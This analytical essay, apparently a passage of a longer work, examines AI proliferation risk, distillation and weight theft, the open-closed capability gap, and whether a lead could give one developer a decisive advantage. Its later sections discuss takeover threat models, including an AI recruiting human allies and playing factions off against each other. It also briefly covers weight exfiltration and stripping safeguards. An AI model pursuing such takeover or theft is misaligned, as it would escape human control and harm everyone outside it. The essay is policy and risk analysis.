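Chinese companies already publish strong open-weight models, so an American company that keeps its weights secret can no longer decide alone how many people hold capable AI. Nobody can take back weights that others have downloaded. Zuckerberg opposes restricting foreign open models because he thinks restrictions would leave people with worse AI and concentrate control of it. He wants to make American models better, partly by allowing distillation and easing the rules on training data. He wants power spread among individuals but not evenly among countries, and he supports export controls on chips and thinks even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable".

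### The danger in each extra holder

The main objection to having many holders is that attack may be cheaper than defence. Bostrom imagines that advances in biology make it cheap to create a microorganism that devastates the natural environment, while protection remains prohibitively expensive. If enough independent groups can make it, somebody eventually releases it by accident, in a war, in a blackmail attempt or out of a wish to end the world.

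Suppose each holder of a powerful AI has a chance *r* of causing a catastrophe in any one year, and that the holders act independently. One holder gets through the year safely with probability 1 − *r*, and all *N* of them do so with probability (1 − *r*)ᴺ. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ

With an invented *r* of one in 10,000, this gives:

| Holders | Chance of catastrophe in one year | Chance in ten years |
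|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 63% | over 99.99% |

As long as the total risk is small, ten times as many holders means almost ten times the risk. Making each holder ten times safer would therefore allow only about ten times as many holders at the same total risk. Bostrom reasoned in much the same way in 1997, when he rejected the idea that everyone should be free to own a nuclear weapon.

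A single holder's *r* may be far higher than the value used in the top row, because it could do things that rivals would otherwise prevent. If a monopolist had a 5% chance each year of causing a disaster or imposing a tyranny, it would be as dangerous as about 513 of the holders in the table. A supporter of many holders can therefore accept the formula and still prefer a few hundred to one. A preference for billions is much harder to defend, because keeping the yearly risk below 5% with a billion holders would require each to have an *r* of less than about one in 20 billion.

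Most of the billions of people Zuckerberg has in mind would use Meta's service without ever holding the weights, so Meta could lower their *r* by building in refusals. But he also promises a private mode in which even Meta cannot see what people do, which would make misuse harder to detect.

Holders who run copies of one flawed model are not independent either. Because their failures tend to coincide, a year with no failures is more likely at a given *r* than the formula implies. But when the flaw does cause failures, there may be no sound system left to contain the damage.

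### Defenders and computing power

The formula also leaves out people who try to prevent the catastrophe, and these defenders grow in number along with attackers. If they stop a share *s* of all attempts, each holder's risk falls from *r* to *r*(1 − *s*). With 10,000 holders, stopping 99% of attempts reduces the yearly risk from 63% to 1%. To keep the risk at 1% as the number of holders grows, the share of attempts that get through has to shrink in proportion, so with a million holders, defenders would have to stop 99.99%.

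In computer security that may be possible, because one person can find a flaw and the repair can protect every copy of the program. Zuckerberg expects superintelligence eventually to make most of the world's code verifiably secure. Biology is harder, since somebody has to test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine. He proposes tighter control of dangerous materials and faster approval of treatments. He also observes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done much damage with them, and says the strategy should change if harmful examples begin to appear. Waiting for examples is reasonable when the first ones are likely to be small, but it is a poor plan against the catastrophes in the table, especially once the weights are public.

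Specialists disagree about whether AI will favour attackers or defenders. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who fear it will help attackers, for instance by enabling states or smaller groups to invent biological weapons. Others worry that AI could find an enemy's nuclear submarines and mobile missiles, but the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat the search even if a superintelligence led it.

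Holders also differ greatly in computing power. Zuckerberg expects police forces and armies to have more of it than criminals, and so to get more intelligence out of the same model. He wants companies to give the government unfinished versions of new models so that it can secure critical systems before the public gets them. If only 20 of the 10,000 holders had enough computing power to cause a catastrophe, the yearly risk would be 0.2%, and a government could monitor all 20. This works for attacks that need large data centres, but fewer attacks will need them as computing gets cheaper and algorithms improve. It also weakens the original case for many holders, because safety would depend on how the few with overwhelming computing power behave.

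Zuckerberg himself describes how the balance could fail. An AI that improves itself might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. If nobody else could do this, a system with just over 1% of the world's computing power would outmatch everyone else combined. He proposes that Meta and others build enough computing capacity to keep their self-improving AI competitive while leaving the large majority for people's own goals. But that majority might not provide most of the intelligence. If a company gave a tenth of its capacity to a system 100 times as efficient as the rest, that system would have about 92% of the company's effective computing power, unless the company passed the improvements on to its other systems. Zuckerberg adds that if self-improving AI shows any sign of harmful behaviour, the laboratories should "coordinate and adjust", which would require competitors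 to agree on a response while each still feared falling behind.

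## How quickly a leader's system is copied

Zuckerberg would value a lead of two months, while Aschenbrenner wanted a year or two. How long a lead a developer can have depends largely on its rivals. By most measurements from 2026, the best Chinese and open-weight models perform about as well as the best American models did four to seven months earlier. Their makers use several methods at once to catch up. A rival can read a paper, hire a researcher, steal a file or train on another model's answers, and it gets something different from each.

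### Rediscovery and published methods

The easiest thing to copy is the knowledge that something can be done. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the research group Epoch AI, compares this to the four-minute mile. Once one laboratory makes a breakthrough, others realise that they can do it too and try harder. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built RoseTTAFold within seven months, knowing only the outline of AlphaFold 2's design. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored about 90%.

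OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, which writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. Several other laboratories released their own within months. Epoch AI thinks the Chinese company DeepSeek may have trained its reasoning model, R1, with a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI used for o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative.

A rival that rediscovers the leader's method still has to train its own model. Even if it understood everything on the day of release, it would need a training run of perhaps three months, while the leader kept improving its own system. Rivals usually also have to find out for themselves what works. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) still use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could learn what works from other people's papers.

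Copying also narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. Epoch AI points out that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If a published technique makes everyone twice as efficient, the tenfold gap remains. Leaders also learn from their rivals' papers, especially from the rivals who publish most. Chip shortages push followers to find savings that a richer company might not bother with, and DeepSeek has found several. But many of the biggest ideas, including reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI.

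### Staff who change employers

Researchers know things that papers leave out, such as which promising ideas failed. A rival can get this knowledge within weeks by hiring one of them.

However, the best-funded companies can pay researchers more. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. People leave OpenAI for smaller companies like France's Mistral AI, but people also move the other way, so the leaders gain knowledge as well as lose it.

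Economists have tried to measure how much companies gain from each other's research. In one study that Epoch AI cites, a firm's market value rose by 2% to 3% when other firms working on similar technology raised their research spending by 10%. Market value is a poor measure of the ability to build AI, but an effect of that size would not make up for a tenfold difference in computing power.

### Stolen weights

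A thief who takes a model's weights gets its full capabilities without paying to train it, and can remove its safeguards with a little more training. The weights don't give him the methods for building the next model or the chips to run this one.

A model's weights are expensive to produce but take up little storage. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, or parameters, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*. At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. If a company limited all traffic leaving its network to one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 32 days to send a file of that size. The limit would give the company time to notice an intruder, but it wouldn't stop an employee from carrying out a drive.

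In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND counted 38 distinct ways to attack a company's weights and described five levels of security. The lowest should stop amateurs, and the highest should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. They advised companies to keep the weights on a few closely monitored systems and give fewer people access. They thought defending against the most capable states would take much more investment over several years.

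The public accusations against Chinese companies in 2026 were mostly about distillation. This is only weak evidence that nobody has stolen a leading model's weights, because a successful thief would have strong reason to keep the theft secret.

### How distillation works

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each one, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In distillation as researchers first defined it, a developer trains the student model to match all of the teacher's probabilities. If *p*(*x*) is the probability the teacher gives to token *x* and *q*(*x*) is the student's, training reduces

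−Σ *p*(*x*) log *q*(*x*)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. The total is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

A rival who pays for access usually sees only the token the teacher chose, so it reduces −log *q*(*x*) for that token. If the teacher chooses *x* with probability *p*(*x*), the average of this quantity equals the sum above. For example, if the teacher gives one word a 70% chance and another 30%, a single answer shows only one of the words, but a thousand answers show roughly 700 of the first and 300 of the second. The rival can therefore still learn the probabilities when they are hidden, but it has to collect more text.

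Copying a leader's system may not require much of its output. Epoch AI calculates that DeepSeek used 800,000 examples, totalling about 4 billion tokens, to distil R1 into smaller models. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, that much text would cost $40,000.

The smaller models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and their scores show what they retained of the larger model's ability. A model's "active parameters" are the ones it uses for each token. AIME is a difficult mathematics contest, MATH is a set of easier contest problems, and GPQA is a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science.

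| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps most of the teacher's score on MATH but less than half on GPQA. The raw GPQA score overstates how much the student retains, because each question has four options and guessing would score 25%. The teacher scores about 46 points above guessing, and the smallest student about 9.

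One likely reason is that a worked solution shows every step, so a student model that can already partly use a method can imitate it. The student learns a fact only if one of the answers contains it, and a small model can store fewer facts. OpenAI's "mini" models also do worse on tasks that need a lot of knowledge. Some of the difference may reflect difficulty, though, since the small students also did badly on AIME, which is a mathematics test.

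Long tasks that require using tools are even harder to learn from a teacher's answers. A record of the teacher's work shows a path that succeeded, but the student will make its own mistakes and has to learn to recover from them. Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, argues that this usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model improves at tasks through trial and error. The follower has to build its own practice tasks and pay for that training.

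Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation makes a follower's computing several times more productive, at least for broad abilities. If it were four times more productive, a tenfold disadvantage in computing would shrink to 2.5-fold. Epoch AI doubts that distillation closes the gap completely. A model also can't get far past the model it imitates by imitation alone, although a company that has caught up this way has a better chance of overtaking the leader with an idea of its own.

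### The accusations of 2026

*How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) describes how the dispute intensified in July, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft", and said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. A day later, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had built a sophisticated platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which earns money when people run any company's models on its chips, said American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that were better value.

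Three American security agencies then made the accusation formally on 8 September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It alleges that they have taken billions of tokens, across millions of requests, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. It calls distillation the core of the companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". It also says this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", which accuses the government of knowing about it but not of ordering it.

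Part of the agencies' case against DeepSeek cannot be right as written. They say that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and its companion V3. The models they list include GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which Epoch AI dates to August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September. R1 had come out in early 2025. Perhaps DeepSeek used the later models to train later versions, such as V3.2 in December, but then the agencies gave the wrong period.

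The agencies also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 had said that the figure covered only the final training run and not the research before it. The fee for the data was probably a small part of the omitted cost, since ten billion tokens at the invented price above would add $100,000 to the figure, or less than 2%. Most of the omitted cost is DeepSeek's earlier research and, if the accusation is true, the American companies' far larger spending on the teacher models.

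China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day in a statement translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). It called the accusation baseless and distillation a common, neutral technique, and it accused the United States of double standards, saying that American companies extensively distil Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the four companies AP approached did not immediately respond.

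The counter-charge has some support. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a newspaper report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data. But Moonshot publishes its weights for others to build on, while American companies forbid rivals to train on their models' answers. China's reply is therefore a better defense of distillation itself than of the alleged breach of terms.

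In October, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that former Google chief Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen American competitiveness, published a report with figures on the allegations. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* reports at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 28.8 million of them to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. All the figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies and wants tighter controls on China. SCSP says nobody has verified them independently.

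If each exchange held 10,000 tokens, as Lambert has suggested, Alibaba's exchanges would total 288 billion tokens and DeepSeek's 1.5 billion. DeepSeek's total would then be smaller than the dataset it used to train its own small student models, which suggests that Claude was not the core of its strategy, although it may have taken more from other companies' models. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, every total would be a tenth as large.

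### How much of Kimi K3 is Claude

The agencies say Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Moonshot credits two changes to the model's design, which it says make K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning computing and data into ability. Moonshot has its own reasons to stress originality, as it reportedly plans to go public within months.

People with no obvious reason to favor Moonshot think both are partly right. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, believes that Claude's answers are clearly part of the explanation but "nothing close to the whole story". He gives more weight to K3's size, since it is the largest open model so far, and notes that its preliminary score on Epoch AI's index is exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. If a new copying campaign had mattered a lot, K3 should have scored above the trend, unless earlier copying had already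 raised it. Fedasiuk, who wants sanctions on laboratories that commit fraud to get access, says that stopping them would only slow Chinese progress. He argues that R1's gains came mainly from DeepSeek's changes to reinforcement learning.

K3's abilities are very uneven. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that human judges ranked it above every other model at coding what users see on a web page. On FrontierMath's hardest problems it scored about 39%, while some American models come close to 90%. British and American government testers also ran it on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn each of 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into a working attack. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 averaged 32.2% and the leading American models 76.2%. The American models gained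 full control in 20 of the 41 tasks and K3 in none.

Distillation would produce a pattern like this. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards against such attacks. The public versions still have them, so a distiller would find few good examples to copy. But a company that cared more about web pages than hacking might end up with the same strengths and weaknesses.

### The gap in months

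Most estimates of a lag use the method that *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) states as a formula. The gap for an open model is *D* − *T*, where *D* is its release date and *T* is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high.

Epoch AI applies the same idea to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so K2.6 was at least five months behind. However, the margin of error is large, with Epoch AI's range for K2.6 running from 148.4 to 159.3. The low end would put K2.6 level with GPT-5, which was over eight months old, and the high end would put it above GPT-5.5, which came out three days later. The comparison is probably somewhat more precise than this range suggests, because some errors will affect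 all the models alike.

Besides its general index, Epoch AI has measured particular skills and reports the results in *Open-weight models*. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* describes a separate estimate for hacking by Britain's AI Security Institute.

| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, general index, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
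| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, general index, since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, judging photos of furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| NDTV, on the British institute | Open-weight and closed models, hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
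| Mowshowitz | Kimi K3 and the best closed models, his own judgement | At least 4 months, probably 6 |

The gap between leaders and followers shows no clear trend. The British institute had put the gap in hacking at six to ten months for most of 2025, so by its measure open models are catching up. On the general index, Epoch AI's average lag for open models rose from three months to four, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as widening slightly since October 2025. According to SCSP, the American lead over China fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 when R1 appeared, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. SCSP adds that such a convergence does not prove that copying caused it.

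All these numbers rely on public tests, which developers know and can train for. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a measured gap of four months could really be seven or eight. According to the analysis, the numbers could also overstate the gap, because people often run open models through outside hosting services, which may degrade them.

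The formula also leaves out whatever the leader has built since *T*. In June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, matching a closed model released 3.4 months before, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60. The formula also counts from release dates, so it leaves out models that the leaders keep for internal use. The amount of progress made in a month varies too. Mowshowitz thinks K3 is fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models were, but that "the months are denser now".

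Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to measuring the gap between open and closed models with a single number, because it hides which skills lag. Epoch AI's figures show open models further behind in hacking than they are overall. This is somewhat reassuring for a leader who wants a head start for defence, since hacking is one of the skills it most needs others to acquire late.

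### What a copy does not include

Someone who downloads or steals a model does not get the computing power needed to run it. Computing power also determines how many experiments a company can run, how many customers it can serve and how large a model it can train next.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the computing capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the rooftop cooling units in satellite pictures to estimate how much heat these could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could use. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips filled the buildings. They put the capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate is quite uncertain, with a 90%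 range of 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of that range would be only about 12% of Colossus 2's capacity.

Comparing two sites leaves out some of China's computing power. A couple of other Chinese sites may be slightly bigger than Horinger, and Chinese companies also rent computing or obtain smuggled chips. But the national comparison looks no better for China. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. China has plenty of electricity, but export controls limit its supply of advanced chips and the fast memory they need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

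The shortage of computing may matter more once AI does much of the work of building AI. Suppose a rival steals a model the day it is finished but has only 7% of the maker's computing. If the maker can run 100,000 copies to develop the next model, the rival can run 7,000. The rival matches the leader that day but probably falls behind again afterwards. Epoch AI expects this effect to become large within a few years and to widen the gap even if the difference in computing stays the same. But 7,000 copies could be more than enough for someone with a single destructive purpose.

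### The falling cost of catching up

Once a model can do something, doing it soon becomes much cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on the hardest GPQA questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004 a question. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year.

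If prices fall 13-fold a year, a follower who arrives seven months late pays about 22% of what the leader paid to get the same score. At the lowest rate that Gundlach and colleagues give, the follower pays about 39%. The follower might pay even less than either figure, because prices fall fastest just after someone first reaches a given score. Roodman and Bye's rate for that early period is 75-fold a year, which would bring the price down to about 8% of the leader's in seven months.

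These are the costs of running a model, but a follower must first train one. Running costs affect training costs, because reinforcement learning and generating practice data consist largely of running models, but a 13-fold fall in running costs doesn't imply a 13-fold fall in training costs. Competition also influences the prices sellers set, so prices can fall faster than the underlying costs.

The economist Alex Tabarrok sees the same figures as good news for the leaders. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), he argues that the threat from open models is smaller than it appears, because the leading companies' models are also becoming cheaper at any given level of ability. A customer who wants last year's ability at a low price may be able to buy it from OpenAI instead of Moonshot. This is a good argument about market share, but it is less help to someone who wants to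 keep a dangerous ability out of other people's hands, because an open model that anyone can run cheaply spreads that ability whether or not it wins many customers.

### Sell it or keep it

A leader that sells access to its model lets rivals train on the model's answers. It can ban suspicious accounts, and Anthropic now has its models summarise their reasoning, which makes their answers less useful as training material. But Tom's Hardware notes that a rival can also buy records of ordinary customers' conversations, which banning the rival's own accounts doesn't prevent. Stronger defences can also make the model worse for honest customers. The American agencies suggest adding noise to a model's answers, for example, but Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* points out that more of this protection can make a model less accurate and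 useful.

If the leader keeps the model to itself, nobody can distil it, but the leader loses the sales that pay for its computing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The leader also loses the scrutiny of outside users and researchers, who find faults that its own staff miss. Selling only to selected customers preserves some of the revenue and scrutiny. Neither approach stops others from rediscovering how to build such a model, especially if they learn that it can be done.

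Heavy spending at the frontier has a similar drawback, because part of whatever the leader gains passes to those behind it. Suppose extra spending brings a new ability forward by *s* months for the leader, and that a share *k* of this speed-up reaches the follower through copying. The lead then grows by

(1 − *k*) × *s*

while everyone else has *k* × *s* fewer months before a second developer has the ability too. If *k* is 0.8 and the leader gains ten months, its lead grows by two months and the follower arrives eight months sooner.

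Nobody has measured *k*. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year, yet Epoch AI's estimate of the gap between open and closed models rose only from three months to four between October 2025 and May 2026. A high *k* could explain this, but so could followers increasing their own spending at a similar rate.

Supporters of an American lead can try to lower *k* with better security and stricter rules on access. But Bessent, quoted by AP, argues that the Chinese distil American models and so can "never get ahead". This implies that *k* is high, which supports ChinaTalk's point that a slower America would slow China too. At a *k* of 0.8, an American delay of ten months would shorten the lead by only two months. This holds only while the follower is behind. Once it has caught up, it has nobody to copy, and its pace depends on its own ideas and chips.

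## Whether a lead is enough to stop rivals

A six-month lead may be enough if the leader can use that time to stop its rivals. Bostrom made the best-known case for this possibility in *Superintelligence* (2014), and the dispute since then has mostly been about how fast AI would have to improve for such a lead to be enough.

### From a fast takeoff to a singleton

Bostrom calls the rise of AI from roughly human ability to superintelligence the "takeoff". Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) summarises his argument that it could leave one power in charge of the world. The leading project in a technology has usually been a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If the takeoff lasts decades, several projects will go through it together, but if it lasts a week, the leader will probably finish before anyone else begins. A rival that begins before the leader finishes may still end up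 far behind, because progress speeds up during the takeoff.

If the leader gets far enough ahead of its rivals, it has a decisive strategic advantage and could use it to form a singleton. Bostrom acknowledges that other factors affect the size of the lead, such as how quickly ideas spread and whether a government seizes the winner's gains.

The leader might also choose not to use its advantage. Bostrom thought a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use it, partly because people avoid large risks. One of Grace's readers gave the example of a gamble that gives a government a 50% chance of ruling the world and a 50% chance of being destroyed. The government would probably decline, but an AI that cared only about the average result might accept.

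Grace adds that AI could become far more capable than humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage. If a company sells its system to thousands of customers who use it for their own purposes, the copies don't act as one power. She notes that new technologies usually spread this way.

### What six months are worth

Suppose AI capability doubles every *d* months. A developer who is *t* months ahead is then more capable than its rival by a factor of

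2^(*t*/*d*)

| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 3 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.26 | 2 |
| 3 months | 1.19 | 1.41 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.41 | 2 | 4 | 64 |
| 12 months | 2 | 4 | 16 | 4,096 |

A six-month lead, about what most measurements now show, makes the leader 1.4 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every year and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. Copying matters most when progress is fast. If a rival uses theft or distillation to cut the lead to one month, the leader's advantage falls from 1.4 times to 1.06 with yearly doubling, and from 64 times to 2 with monthly doubling.

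The table can mislead because *t* and *d* are not independent. Suppose capability doubles once a year and a rival is six months, or half a doubling, behind. If progress then becomes 12 times as fast for both, the rival needs only two weeks to cover the same half doubling, and the leader remains 1.4 times as capable.

The leader can get 64 times ahead only if it speeds up first. If AI starts to double every month once it passes some threshold, and the rival reaches that threshold six months after the leader, the leader's AI will have doubled six times by then. Bostrom's argument depends on something like this. But a rival that can rent or copy the leader's AI to do its own research will speed up at nearly the same time. A leader who wants a decisive advantage therefore has good reason to keep its best research models to itself.

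### How large a factor would be decisive

In a reply that Grace published with her summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that small groups with a new technology rarely dominate anyone. They usually sell it because it is worth more when more people use it, and the rest of the world does more research than they do. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. He thought such a jump was conceivable but unlikely.

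A factor of 10,000 is a little over 13 doublings. At one doubling a month, the team would need a lead of about 13 months, and at one a year it would need about 13 years. A large country would need a much shorter lead. The United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's output, so it would match all other countries combined if it became three times as productive as they are. That takes about 1.6 doublings, or 19 months at one doubling a year. But the whole economy would have to improve that much, and factories and power stations improve more slowly than software.

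One of Grace's readers objected that a project needn't outproduce the world, since it could defeat the main armies or steal what others produce. Christiano replied that even a thousandfold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He thought governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant company's assets than the company was to steal from the rest of the world and get away with it. He took more seriously the possibility that a resource that had hardly mattered could suddenly become the most important one. If that resource were AI research, a company with 0.01% of the world's wealth might hold 90% of the resource that mattered most.

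Other readers pointed to Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred Spaniards. Critics answered that disease had weakened the empires and that many local people had joined the invaders. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thought the local allies made the comparison better, because an AI would also recruit human allies and play factions off against each other. The example shows that people can badly underestimate an attacker by counting its soldiers or money. It is weaker evidence about an opponent with nuclear weapons and spies in the attacker's camp.

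### A decisive lead without a sudden jump

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that even then, one project might get far enough ahead to take over.

He borrowed Elo ratings from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country would have had at least a 400-point advantage over the entire world of 30 years earlier. For example, he thought the Germany of 1939 could have defeated the world of 1910. Nobody conquered the world, because several countries modernised together and kept each other in check. If history ran 10 to 100 times faster, a 30-year lead would shrink to between about four months and three years.

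Kokotajlo thought a project could get that far ahead because spying and leaks, which depend on people and institutions, would not speed up as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. The leading project could use others' published discoveries while keeping its own secret, and fund itself with money from investors or a government. He gave at least a 30% chance that some project or AI would be able to take over, whether or not it chose to.

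He later said that his original argument contained a big mistake. One weak step is that he treats the lead as a fixed number of months while everything else accelerates. A rival whose research also runs 10 times faster needs only a tenth of the time to repeat what the leader did. Hoarding is also harder in a booming economy, because rivals who sell their technology can spend the income on more chips. His argument works best for a government, which can tax the boom to pay for a secret project.

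### Is AI speeding up AI research?

This all depends on *d*, and especially on whether AI is shortening *d* inside the leading companies. Anthropic published the most detailed figures in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records and internal messages and sorted them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude then investigated how much of the work in each category AI was doing, and a separate Claude model graded the result from 0 (no AI) to 5 (no human).

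At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's main internal platform.

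These figures measure how much AI takes part, which is different from how much faster the research goes. If AI speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor of *s*, and people do the rest at the old pace, the whole job goes faster by

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If the 26% that Claude leads took no time and nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. If AI doubled the speed of 90% of the work, research would go about 1.8 times as fast. This is a rough model, because tasks differ in length and AI also lets people try things they would otherwise have skipped. But it fits Anthropic's August risk report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

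A twofold speed-up would at best shorten the doubling time from 12 months to six, raising the value of a six-month lead from a factor of 1.4 to a factor of 2. Doubling every month would take a twelvefold speed-up. So in August, AI was clearly accelerating research at one leading company, but not by nearly enough to make a lead of a few months decisive.

The trend matters more than the August level, and it has alarmed forecasters. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company with an automated coder would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using the AI for their work. The group's August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), shortened its forecasts only slightly, but its November update shortened them sharply. Everyone who wrote the November update now thinks that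 AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

Christiano has become more worried too. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #195* that Christiano went on a podcast in November to warn that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year. This is consistent with Christiano's earlier view, since he had always expected gradual change to be very fast by historical standards.

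Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which models rerun the work behind published papers. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test 15 months later. But Anthropic says that public tests like this cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) doubt that self-improvement would give anyone a lasting lead. They argue that technologies usually bring diminishing returns, and that chips, factories and electricity will eventually limit progress. Unless the returns are exponential, they say, rivals will catch up soon after their own systems begin to improve themselves. The formula supports the slightly stronger claim that steady exponential growth only preserves the leader's advantage. To widen it, each doubling has to come faster than the one before. If doublings slow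 from every three months to every twelve, a six-month lead shrinks from a fourfold advantage to a 1.4-fold one.

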